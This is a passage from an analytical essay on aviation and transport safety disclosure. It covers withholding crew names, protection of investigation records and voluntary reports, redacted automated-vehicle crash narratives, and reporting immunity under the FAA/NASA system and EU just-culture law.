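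### The case for withholding names

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), which represents pilots and so has a stake in the question, makes the fullest argument for withholding names. Its *Deidentified Accident Reporting* (2024) argues mainly that a name has no safety value. A report can give the pilot's age, licences, checks, flying experience, duty time and medical condition, which analysts can use to spot similar risks elsewhere. In IFALPA's view, adding the name would serve only to attribute blame.

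This seems right about prevention in a single case. An airline can change its training after reading that a tired captain with few hours on the type landed too fast, without knowing the captain's name. It is less clearly right across cases, because outsiders can't tell whether two reports concern the same pilot. Investigators and regulators can, but the public has to trust them to notice. IFALPA's list also includes details that could easily identify a pilot. Exact age and hours flown would be a poor choice for a near-miss report, though they reveal little after a crash if reporters already know the crew.

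The federation is also concerned about harm to crew members. IFALPA's *Detrimental Effects of Identifying Crew Members in Accident Reports* (2024) describes surviving pilots who feel guilt even when they did not cause the accident, have flashbacks and intrusive memories, and sometimes never return to work. Publicity could deepen the trauma. IFALPA also warns that crew who cooperate willingly may not realise that their names and addresses could become public.

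IFALPA also argues that the aftermath of Air Canada flight 624's hard landing in 2015 could lead other pilots and controllers to say less. The flight's pilots took full part in the Canadian investigation, understanding that the law protected their statements. A class action lawsuit later named them, although by IFALPA's account they had followed company procedures. A rule against naming people in investigation reports would not have stopped the plaintiffs from suing them, so the example better supports limits on how courts use evidence. Neither paper has data on whether pilots have become less willing to talk.

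IFALPA accepts that crews may face criminal, civil or disciplinary proceedings, but it wants the regulator or the courts, not the investigators, to decide what part an individual played.

### The killing of the Überlingen controller

The federation's example of violence is the most serious in this debate. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Peter Nielsen was the only controller on duty at Skyguide, the Swiss company that managed the airspace. Vitaly Kaloyev lost his wife and two children in the crash and blamed Nielsen.

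Prosecutors alleged that Kaloyev paid a detective to find Nielsen's address, according to RFE/RL. He arrived in Switzerland six days before the killing. On 24 February 2004 he walked from his hotel to the house, and when a neighbour asked what he wanted, he held up a piece of paper with Nielsen's name on it. The neighbour pointed out the door, the Mail & Guardian reported. Kaloyev stabbed Nielsen to death in front of his family. A court convicted him of premeditated homicide in October 2005 and sentenced him to eight years. A later ruling cut the sentence to five and a quarter years, and the country's highest court ordered his release in November 2007, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Swiss order air controllers killer freed* (2007).

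IFALPA cites Kaloyev's killing of the controller Nielsen as a case in which a controller's "publicly disclosed identity" led to an attack. But the Taipei Times (2004) reported that the controller "had never been formally identified under Swiss privacy laws", and that Danish media had given his name. The authorities therefore appear to have withheld the name, but Kaloyev still found him. Only one controller was on duty, so anyone who could find out who had worked that night could identify him.

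The killing is good evidence that identification can be deadly, but it does little to show that a naming ban would prevent such attacks, since a determined relative with money and nearly twenty months to search got past one. A ban probably does more to stop impulsive threats and harassment, because it forces people to make an effort before they can act. It is also unclear how often such attacks happen. IFALPA refers to "numerous cases" but describes only this one.

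To understand Skyguide's part in the collision, the public most needed to know how the company had staffed the night shift. A Swiss court later convicted four of its managers over the collision and acquitted four other employees, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty*. The judge said that leaving the whole Zurich centre to a single controller at night went "completely against" the principles of air traffic safety. Some radar systems were also down for repairs. An account that focused on the named controller would have directed readers to the person with the least power over the staffing and repairs.

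### Names that come out anyway

Air India flight 171 had two pilots, so the question of who moved the fuel switches, if either of them did, is a real case of *k* = 2. The preliminary report quoted one pilot questioning the other without identifying either. A reader relying only on the report had even odds of guessing which pilot was speaking, but press reports soon blamed the captain. His 91-year-old father and a pilots' federation asked India's Supreme Court for an inquiry under a former judge. In November 2025 the judges assured the father that the preliminary report made "no insinuation" against his son, according to India Today NE's *Supreme Court assures Air India pilot's father*.

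The same thing happened again in 2026, after a court filing disclosed that investigators had conducted a "psychological autopsy", a study of a dead person's state of mind, without saying whose. The Standard's *Who were the two pilots who flew the Air India jet* responded to the filing by naming both men and giving their ages, licences, flying hours and family details. It also reported the captain's father as saying that two officials from the investigation bureau had visited him and implied that his son had cut off the fuel. If his account is accurate, the officials privately undermined the reputation that the bureau had protected in its published report.

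When *k*, the number of people who fit a description, is small, a vague disclosure can harm the wrong person as well as the right one. If only two people fit, both come under suspicion, and at least one family may have to live with a false accusation. Investigators would probably do better not to reveal that such a finding exists until they can publish its result, or to say that they examined both pilots, if they did.

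Names regularly become public through the courts, because lawsuits identify the people who bring them and often the people they concern. In countries that hold inquests, the coroner has to establish in public who died. The naming rule leaves such disclosures to other institutions, so they are not failures of the rule.

Families have a strong claim to know what happened, and the rules partly recognise it. Under the EU regulation, investigators must give information to victims and their relatives before making it public, unless this would compromise the investigation. Families' claim to know who did it is more contentious. IFALPA would send them to the regulator or the courts, which is a fair answer where proceedings happen, as they did after Überlingen, but less satisfying where the case settles or the government never prosecutes.

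The families' claim seems strongest for senior decision-makers. A manager who approved unsafe staffing had time to consider the choice and made it on behalf of an organisation, whereas a controller who misjudged two aircraft had only seconds to decide. Annex 13 does not make this distinction, and it is unclear whether a manager who was nowhere near the crash counts as a person "involved" in it.

### When officials stay silent

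Withholding a name can lead other people to spread a wrong one. After the Washington collision, social media users claimed that the helicopter's pilot was Jo Ellis, a transgender woman who flew Black Hawks for the Virginia Army National Guard. Ellis had nothing to do with the flight, and on 31 January 2025, two days after the crash, she posted a "proof of life" video. The Army identified the pilot who had died as Captain Rebecca Lobach on 1 February, according to *Social Media Posts Misidentify Pilot Killed in Midair Collision Over D.C* (2025), by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org.

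Ellis sued Matt Wallace, an influencer with more than two million followers, for defamation. The NZ Herald reported that one of his posts suggested the crash might have been a "trans terror attack". That post had 4.8 million views, according to *Trans Pilot Blamed For Deadly American Airlines Crash Was 100 Miles Away* on the aviation blog View from the Wing. Ellis says that Wallace's campaign reached more than 18 million people in total and led to threats. Wallace tried to have the case dismissed and failed.

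If the Army had named Lobach at once, it might well have spared Ellis some of the abuse, but it would not have ended the false claims. On 2 and 3 February, after the Army had published Lobach's name and photograph, new posts attached her name to a picture of a former White House press aide. Naming Lobach, who had died, also exposed her family to a political argument about whether she had deserved her job.

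Annex 13 offers a partial remedy for false naming. For accidents that draw heightened public attention, it recommends that investigators release relevant facts in the early days, partly to keep the information in circulation as accurate as possible. An authority could use this recommendation to deny a false name without giving the true one, since paragraph 5.12.3 covers only people who were involved. Ruling out one Black Hawk pilot among all those in US service tells the public almost nothing about the others, but ruling out one pilot in a crew of two identifies the other.

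An authority that always denies false names will also teach reporters to treat a refusal to comment as confirmation. The NTSB avoids this by refusing to confirm any name, but the policy works only if all staff follow it. In July 2013, six days after Asiana flight 214 crashed at San Francisco, a television station asked the board to check four supposed pilots' names that were a racist hoax. A summer intern confirmed them, acting "outside the scope of his authority", according to the board's apology in the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana* (2013). The station broadcast the names and cited the board as its source.

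Employers can correct a misidentification more easily than investigators can, because employers know who was on duty and aren't bound by the investigators' naming rules. The Army's announcement about Lobach included a statement from her family. Employers of civilian crews could also name crew members this way if they first told the relatives and asked for their consent, much as EU law requires for passengers and Australian law requires for anyone named in a report. If a family refused, it would keep its privacy, but strangers might go on blaming the wrong person.

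## Investigation records and company information kept from release

An investigation report contains only part of what investigators collect. They also hold interviews, cockpit recordings, medical files and company documents, which injured passengers, journalists, prosecutors and regulators often ask to see. A protected record is investigation material, such as a witness statement, that the law keeps from release or from other uses. Investigators defend this protection by arguing that people will tell them less if their words can later appear in court or in a newspaper. Companies want their own information kept private because competitors could exploit it.

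### What Annex 13 protects

Paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 lists the records that an investigating country must not make available for purposes other than the investigation, unless a designated authority approves:

- cockpit voice recordings, airborne image recordings and transcripts of either
- statements that investigators took from witnesses
- communications between people who were operating the aircraft
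- medical or private information about the people involved
- air traffic control recordings and their transcripts
- analysis and opinions by the investigators and by other countries' representatives
- the draft final report

ICAO gives cockpit recordings the widest protection, which begins at the moment of the accident and applies regardless of who holds them. It protects other investigation records only while the investigating authority has custody or control of them, so it covers a controller's statement to accident investigators but not one to the police. Protection continues after the final report is published.

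The list omits some important evidence. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016), which offers guidance to governments, explains that raw data from the flight data recorder is not protected in an accident investigation, although the investigators' analysis of it is. The manual also treats radio calls that anyone can pick up as public, and its concerns about disclosure cover only conversations inside the control room. Annex 13 lists air traffic control recordings without making that distinction.

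### How the balancing test works

A country may release a listed record if its "competent authority" decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. ICAO calls this the balancing test. Suppose a passenger injured when a jet ran off a runway sues the airline and asks for the captain's statement to investigators. The ICAO manual would take the request through six steps:

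1. Identify the competing public interest. Here it is the administration of justice, so a court would normally decide. An administrative body might handle a journalist's request, and the investigating authority might handle one from the aviation regulator, provided the two are independent of each other.
2. Check that the record is on the list and, unless it is a cockpit recording, that the investigators hold it.
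3. Send the request to the original source if there is one. Investigators should keep copies rather than originals where possible, so that a court can seek a pilot's medical file from the doctor. In this case the lawyers can question the captain.
4. Ask whether the case turns on a disputed fact that nobody can establish without the record. This step applies only to criminal, civil, administrative and disciplinary proceedings. If other evidence settles when the captain braked, the statement stays protected and the test goes no further.
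5. Weigh the reasons for disclosure against the reasons for protection.
6. Write down the reasons for the decision, so that later witnesses and decision-makers can see how the authority treats such requests.

ICAO lists nine factors for the fifth step. They include why the record exists, why the requester wants it, whether the person concerned consents, whether editors can de-identify or summarise it, and whether someone needs it urgently to prevent a serious risk to life. Signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent also count, but public curiosity alone does not justify release. The manual gives a person's consent much more weight than their awareness that a record might be released, and warns that breaking a promise of confidentiality is likely to reduce trust in investigators.

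ICAO does not say how much weight each factor should get. The factors are hard to compare because an injured passenger's need for evidence is concrete, while the harm from releasing records is a prediction about what unknown witnesses will do after some future accident. The manual suggests looking at past cases and at statements from people in the industry, but those people often have an interest in secrecy. Much therefore depends on who decides, since a judge with a claimant in the courtroom will probably give that claimant's needs more weight than an investigating authority would.

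A legislature can weigh the interests for and against release once for a whole category of records and write the result into law, so the government need not weigh them again for each request.

The test does not apply to some records. Countries must keep cockpit audio and images from the public however strong the case for release, though a court may still obtain them. They must also keep the draft final report from the public, because it may change after other countries comment on it.

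Investigators may include protected records in the final report without applying the test, but only the parts relevant to their analysis. The transcript of the Washington collision, for example, has symbols in place of irrelevant words. Annex 13 makes this exception only for the final report and its appendices, so it is less clear what standard applied when India's investigators described a cockpit exchange in their preliminary report on Air India flight 171.

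### Withheld, inadmissible or secret

People often call a document "protected" without saying which of three possible legal effects it has. A document can have any of them without the others.

An exemption from freedom-of-information law lets an agency refuse a request. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the exemptions by themselves do not require refusal, so an agency may release an exempt document if no other law forbids it. Exclusion from evidence only keeps a document out of a trial. A duty not to disclose requires the agency to withhold the document even if it would prefer to publish it.

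The statutes and regulations that govern the NTSB apply these effects in different combinations:

| NTSB document | May the NTSB refuse a public request? | May a party use it in a suit for damages? | Must the NTSB keep it secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board accident report, with the probable cause | No, the NTSB publishes it | No | No |
| Investigators' factual reports | No, once the docket is open | Yes | No |
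| Cockpit audio | Yes | Only if a judge finds it necessary for a fair trial | Yes |
| Parts of the cockpit transcript that the board finds relevant | No, the NTSB must publish them | Yes | No |
| Internal staff memo advising the board | Usually | Rarely, because litigants cannot normally obtain it | No |

Anyone can read the accident report that states the probable cause, but Congress barred its use in civil suits for damages arising from the accident. Cockpit audio is never released to the public, but a judge who finds that the transcript is not enough for a fair trial can let the parties listen under an order that forbids them to share it.

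This arrangement grew out of a promise the FAA made when the United States first required cockpit voice recorders in 1964. The agency agreed that the recorders' only purpose was accident investigation and that it would not use them to fine pilots or take away their licences. It also pointed out that it could not bind the courts, according to the ICAO manual. Congress later set the conditions for using the recordings in court.

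Other countries treat final reports differently. In *Rogers v. Hoyle*, a claim over a fatal biplane crash, the English High Court admitted the British investigators' report as evidence in 2013, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision the next year. ICAO's manual cites the case as an outcome that legislation could have prevented. Annex 13 only recommends that countries consider limits, such as allowing courts to use a report's facts but not its analysis. Under the American rule, claimants who want to prove the cause must pay experts to repeat work that the NTSB has already done, but investigators can state a probable cause without worrying that a jury will treat it as a verdict.

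### A cockpit recording in a Canadian court

The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022) arose from the Air Canada accident that IFALPA cites as a reason for pilots to say less. In March 2015, flight 624 from Toronto, with 138 people aboard, hit the ground short of the runway at Halifax in wind and snow, and 25 people went to local hospitals. The passengers' class action named the pilots, the airline, the manufacturer Airbus, the airport and others.

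Airbus asked the court for the cockpit voice recording as part of its defence. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which investigates accidents and had already published its report, held the only copy. The board, the airline and its pilots opposed the request.

Canadian law makes such recordings privileged, so nobody has to produce them in legal proceedings unless a court or coroner approves. The judge must listen to the recording in private and give the board a chance to comment, and may then order disclosure if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. The judge in Nova Scotia ordered disclosure, and the Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two.

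Justice Nicholas Kasirer, writing for the majority, presumed that the recording should stay private. The party asking for it must show that it is necessary to decide an important issue and that the evidence is not available elsewhere. Relevance is not enough, even though a recording is nearly always better evidence than memory. A judge should first consider whether the published report or witness statements could refresh the pilots' memories.

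Airbus met this standard with a chart of what the pilots could not remember. They did not recall whether they had received weather updates, or whether, after hearing that visibility had fallen, they had discussed using another runway or diverting. The missing information was directly relevant to whether they had flown with due care.

The board also argued that courts could harm safety by releasing recordings too often, because pilots might erase them. It cited cases in which crews may have overwritten data, though it was unclear whether anyone had done so on purpose. It also cited New Zealand, where crews may have disabled recorders after a court ruling. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this argument as implausible and undocumented, and found it wrong in principle to create a privilege because its beneficiaries might otherwise break the law. The majority accepted that pilots might speak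 less freely in the cockpit if disclosure became routine, but thought this risk easy to exaggerate.

According to the Commercial Litigation Blog, the judge also limited access to the recording to the parties and their experts, consultants, insurers and lawyers. The order required them to destroy the recording once the case was over. Canadian law separately bans the use of cockpit recordings in disciplinary proceedings against pilots. Kasirer agreed with an earlier ruling that a public report describing a cockpit conversation can invade a pilot's privacy more than giving the recording to a few litigants.

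The two dissenting judges agreed with much of this test but thought the Nova Scotia judge had misapplied it. He had given weight to the case being a class action, which they considered irrelevant, and had said that the recording was important for a "complete understanding" of what the crew knew. They also thought he should have heard the board's arguments in private. They would have sent the matter to a different judge, since nobody on the Supreme Court had heard the recording.

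The majority agreed that both of the judge's remarks were mistaken but held that neither had changed the result, which makes the ruling a little less strict in practice than its test suggests. Pilots usually have gaps in their memory of a crash, and their decisions in the last minutes are central to most lawsuits over a bad landing, so many claimants could probably meet the necessity requirement. The conditions on access may protect pilots more than the privilege does.

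### The MH17 reports that no journalist may see

On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. In 2018 the Dutch broadcaster RTL asked the Dutch government what reports it had received about Ukrainian airspace before the disaster, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't can keep info on run-up to MH17 disaster confidential*. The minister refused, citing Dutch law and the EU regulation on occurrence reports. RTL appealed to the Netherlands' Council of State, which asked the EU's highest court to interpret the regulation.

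On 18 January 2024, the court ruled that information national authorities hold about an aviation occurrence is confidential, and that neither the public nor the media has a right to it "in any form" (reproduced in EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-451/22 / Judgment*, 2024). The ruling left national judges no room to balance competing interests, and RTL could not claim special access as a watchdog.

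The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024) summarises the reasoning. EU lawmakers built a system in which authorities collect, share and analyse reports to improve safety, and confidentiality is central to it. Confidentiality therefore covers everything the authorities gather or write for that purpose, which they may not use for anything else. The judges accepted that this restricts freedom of expression and information. They considered the restriction proportionate because journalists can still look for the same facts elsewhere, and because authorities or courts may choose to disclose information if this is compatible with aviation safety.

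Annex 13's balancing test covers accident investigation records, such as the recording in the Canadian case. The occurrence reports in the European case fall under separate ICAO rules on safety management. Canada's parliament left judges to weigh the competing interests for each recording, whereas EU lawmakers had in effect weighed them in advance for all occurrence reports.

Weighing secrecy against disclosure once, instead of for each request, makes the rule predictable, so a pilot who files a report in the EU can be fairly sure that no journalist will obtain it by asking for it. But the rule is less suited to RTL's request, which sought what a government had learned about a war zone that airliners were still crossing. That question has little to do with a pilot's or controller's fear of embarrassment, and a summary without names could have answered it. The court left it to the authorities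 and courts to initiate and control any such release, so in a case like this the government may be deciding whether to publish evidence about its own conduct.

Dutch media also failed in a separate request for minutes of ministerial meetings and internal cabinet reports from the days after the MH17 crash. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, ruled for the government in April 2026, according to Dutch News' *Government can keep MH17 cabinet papers secret, court rules* (2026). It found that the Dutch authorities had properly considered the relevant principles. The case concerned the confidentiality of government deliberations rather than safety reporting.

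### Voluntary reports from nuclear plants

In the United States, the best-known case about voluntary safety reports concerns nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects plants' accounts of mishaps and sends the lessons to other plants. INPO gave its reports to the NRC, the nuclear regulator, on condition that the NRC not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

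The NRC refused to release INPO's reports under Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from outside the government. Since 1974 courts had asked whether release would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information that companies have to submit. For information they submit voluntarily, it held by seven votes to four that a document is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met this easier standard and stayed secret.

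The court reasoned that the government benefits from information supplied voluntarily, and that suppliers will stop providing it if they cannot rely on its confidentiality. Critical Mass objected that the NRC had the power to demand the reports, and that agencies and companies could avoid scrutiny by calling such submissions voluntary. The majority replied that the Freedom of Information Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

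The objection is serious. A regulator that accepts voluntary reports may learn more, or learn it sooner, than it would by writing a rule, but it gives up the public's access to that information, and people outside the agency can't easily tell whether the exchange was worthwhile. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals court judge, warned in dissent that suppliers could make whole categories of information confidential just by withholding them long enough to establish a custom.

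In 2019 the Supreme Court removed much of the difference between voluntary and compulsory submissions. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* concerned a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much each shop received from the government's food stamp programme. The court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether information can be confidential without that assurance.

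Since 2016, agencies may withhold exempt information only if they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if a law prohibits release. But the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Agencies therefore often must withhold company information even under exemptions that would normally let them choose whether to release it.

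### Redacted crash reports from automated vehicles

These rules now affect what the public can learn about crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes under a standing general order. The order covers automated driving systems, which drive without human supervision in some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises.

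NHTSA publishes the reports in a table that shows each crash's location, the vehicle's speed, the type of object it struck and the severity of any injuries. The order let companies claim confidentiality for three other items: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions for which the company designed the system), and the written narrative of the crash.

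The narrative matters most because, without it, a reader might learn that a car struck a cyclist at 15 miles per hour but not whether the cyclist had run a red light or the car had failed to yield. Redacting the narrative can therefore hide evidence that the company was at fault or that it was not.

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. The deadline for reporting the most serious crashes went from one day to five. Companies no longer had to report a crash involving only driver assistance merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if property damage exceeded $1,000. They could still ask NHTSA to withhold their narratives. The amendment probably reduced what the public can see mainly by making fewer crashes reportable, because crashes that companies don't have to report do not appear in the table.

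Companies used the option very differently. In the data NHTSA published through 2025, Tesla's crash narratives were routinely blacked out, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, left most of its own readable. In 2024 *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the withheld information about Tesla crashes. Tesla argued in 2025 that releasing it would help competitors judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed.

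Tesla's argument is strongest for a full list of crashes by software version, because the list would make its products easy to compare. The argument is weaker for the version number itself, which a Tesla displays to the driver. Its argument for withholding narratives is between these in strength. Some narratives may describe how the software classified an object, which a rival might find useful, but a bystander could have seen the direction each vehicle was travelling and the colour of the traffic light.

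The current legal test looks first at whether the company itself keeps the information private, so Waymo's openness does little to undermine Tesla's claim. It also means that a company that redacts every narrative has better evidence of confidentiality than one that redacts only the sensitive passages. Ginsburg warned of something close to this in 1992. A requester could still argue that an account of a collision is not commercial information, or that releasing the visible facts would cause no foreseeable harm.

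NHTSA could avoid much of the dispute by splitting the narrative into two fields. One would describe what an observer at the scene could have seen, and companies could not redact it. The other would cover the system's internal workings, and companies could still claim confidentiality for it. California offers some evidence that publishing the first field is workable. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has for years posted collision reports from companies testing automated vehicles, including each company's account of what happened, and companies have continued to test there. Those reports are compulsory, so they are not evidence of how much these companies would disclose voluntarily.

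## Protection from punishment for people who report

Keeping a reporter's name secret and promising not to punish them are different protections. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, recalls flying across a corner of the controlled airspace around a Californian airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, so he thought he had permission to enter. He reported this to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA. If radar data had led the FAA to him, it would have known his name and what he had done, but its own policy would have stopped it from fining him or suspending his licence.

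Suppose a second pilot cuts the same corner on purpose to save ten minutes, and also reports it to NASA. NASA would remove that pilot's name too. But if the FAA identified the aircraft on radar, it could suspend the pilot's licence, because its promise of immunity covers only accidental violations. Accascina's violation was accidental, so he had immunity even if the FAA knew who he was.

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who directed the NASA system in the 1990s, distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity stops the regulator from using a report against its author. Transactional immunity stops the regulator from punishing the act, even if it learns of the act another way. The second pilot has only use immunity.

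### Why the FAA handed its scheme to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

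The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975 and offered to waive punishment for most violations that people reported, but it received few reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces distrust of the FAA to its earlier study of near midair collisions. People who had contributed to that study believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Reynard adds that people hesitate to describe their own errors to an authority that can discipline them.

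In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports, and the new system opened in April 1976. NASA already had researchers studying human error in aviation, and it had no power over anyone's licence. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the early intake as about 400 reports a month. Sending reports to NASA probably mattered more than the offer of leniency, which the FAA had already made. But the FAA also won support from pilots' and controllers' organisations by agreeing to remove airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database, so the effect of moving to NASA is hard to isolate.

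### How NASA removes the reporter's identity

Anyone in aviation can file a report. The current procedure, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's briefing, has six steps:

1. The reporter describes the event on a paper or online form. One section, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns an accident or a crime. If so, it sends the report, with the name still on it, to the FAA and to the NTSB or the Justice Department.
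3. Two analysts read every other report within five working days. If a hazard is urgent, they send an alert without identifying details to whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts also remove other people's names and any details that could identify those involved.
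6. NASA destroys the original report.

The report is confidential until the fifth step and anonymous afterwards, since even NASA can no longer tell who wrote it. The reporter then holds the only proof of filing. To claim the waiver, a pilot accused of a violation must show the FAA the strip, which reveals that they filed a report. This does the pilot little harm, because the FAA already knows about the violation by then. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

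To qualify for the waiver, the reporter must send the report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they learned of it or should have learned of it. *Time to file a NASA report*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, explains that until 2011 the 10 days ran from the flight itself. A pilot who learned a month later that they had strayed into closed airspace had already missed the deadline.

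### What the FAA waives

If the reporter meets the conditions, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence. It may still formally find that the person broke a rule, and that finding disqualifies them from another waiver for five years. They can go on filing reports. The protections depend on what happened and when the person reported it:

| What the report describes | Does NASA withhold the name from the FAA? | Can the FAA use the report as evidence? | Can the FAA impose a penalty based on other evidence? |
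|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental violation, reported in time | Yes | No | No |
| Accidental violation, reported late | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accidental violation by someone with an FAA finding in the past five years | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accident or crime | No | Yes | Yes |

The FAA also refuses the waiver when the event shows that someone lacks the competence to hold a licence.

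The original waiver was much more generous. From 1976, one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident, unless the case involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing what he called "blanket immunity" because it made enforcement too difficult. The president of AOPA called the plan "a blow against safety and a return to ignorance". Under the compromise that followed, the waiver covered only people who filed their own reports. The conditions were the same as today's, except that the 10 days always ran from the violation.

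Reynard thought that a reporting system might succeed without the waiver but not without use immunity. Most of those involved in 1979 from outside the FAA considered the waiver indispensable. Use immunity has the firmer legal basis, because a federal regulation forbids the FAA to use the reports in enforcement, while the waiver appears in an advisory circular that by its own terms does not have the force of law. Neither protection prevents an airline from disciplining its own pilots.

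### What NASA publishes

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023, after one alert, Los Angeles International Airport said it would repaint and enlarge a closed-pavement marking and move it closer to the runway edge.

Analysts combine reports of the same event and select which ones to enter in the public database. NASA also publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter. The database is useful for learning how errors happen, but it can't show how often they happen, because reporting is voluntary and analysts choose what to include.

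NASA (2021) describes de-identification as a case-by-case process that needs analysts with operational experience. The analysts also replace company names, according to Reynard. This protects reporters, because a small airline's name could reveal who wrote the report, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether one airline's crews keep reporting the same problem. Companies therefore get much of the secrecy that the system gives individuals, but they do not get immunity.

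### Just culture in European law

Reporting to the NASA system is voluntary, whereas the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report significant occurrences, including their own mistakes. The regulation combines this duty with a policy it calls just culture. Employers and authorities should not punish people for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but should not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

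Under the regulation, a government may not start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that it knows about only because someone reported it. This protection is subject to national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still be able to act. In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use the report against its author or anyone mentioned in it. An employer may not treat these people unfavourably because of the report's contents.

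The word "only" makes the EU protection narrower than the FAA's in one respect. This rule does not stop a European authority from bringing a case if it also learns of the reported violation from radar. The FAA never sees reports of ordinary violations, so its waiver matters only when it learns of a violation some other way. European law is broader in another respect, because it restricts employers as well as the regulator.

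The European protections have two exceptions, wilful misconduct and what is in effect gross negligence. The second requires a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional care, and the conduct must have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. An ordinary mistake with terrible consequences does not meet this test. The United Kingdom kept both exceptions in its version of the article, *Protection of the information source*.

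The regulation does not prevent injured passengers from suing. It also does not protect someone who is mentioned in a colleague's report but deliberately failed to report the same event despite a duty to do so.

### When everyone takes the shortcut

Suppose an airline's manual tells pilots to complete the take-off checklist while the aircraft is stationary. Most crews do it while taxiing to avoid losing their departure slots, and so do the captains who train them. One captain doing this fails to notice that the flaps are in the wrong position. An alarm sounds as she applies power, so she stops, sets the flaps and departs safely. She then reports the event under her own name.

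The EU definition of just culture supports arguments for both the pilot and the airline. She acted as she was trained, but she knew the manual required something else, so the airline could call her conduct a wilful violation. The regulation removes protection for "wilful misconduct" but does not define the term. If it covers any deliberate departure from a procedure, she would lose her protection, as would almost every other pilot at the airline who reported a similar event.

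A narrower reading seems better. A 2006 text of ICAO's *Legal Guidance for the Protection of Information* stated that people should lose protection if they acted with intent to cause damage or knowing that damage would probably result. The captain had neither that intent nor that knowledge. The gross negligence exception does not fit well either, because it is hard to call a risk obvious when the airline's own instructors were taking it.

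Under the FAA's test, the waiver might depend on which act the FAA treated as the violation, because the captain set the flaps wrongly by accident but did the checklist early on purpose.

The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, Finland's transport regulator, separates routine violations from reckless ones. One prompt covers cases in which people thought everyone in the organisation would have done the same. Its measures include finding out why staff do not follow a procedure and whether the procedure is adequate.

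If common practice always excused a violation, staff at the worst-run airlines would have the most protection. An airline can avoid this by treating a shortcut differently once it knows about it. Suppose a captain reports completing a checklist while taxiing, as other crews commonly do, and the airline describes the mistake in a notice telling all crews to stop. The next captain who does it is disregarding an obvious risk, and a manager who ignores the practice has no excuse either. The airline could not have sent the notice so soon if the first captain had been too afraid to report.

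The employer usually decides first whether the captain's conduct is protected from punishment, and it has an interest in blaming the captain because it would otherwise have to admit that its own supervision failed. The regulation requires each country to designate a body to which staff can complain. But the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that only a limited number of countries had done so, and the Commission opened infringement proceedings. Only 4 of the 31 participants in an industry workshop knew of such a body in their country. The Commission could not determine whether employers were following their own just culture rules.

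Fear of reprisals may still discourage staff from reporting. The European Transport Workers' Federation, a trade union body, raised this concern in 2026 in *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns*, especially about airlines that fly on behalf of other airlines and employ crews across several countries. Unions have an interest in stronger protections, but such complaints are to be expected where staff have nobody independent to turn to.

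### When airlines and unions fell out

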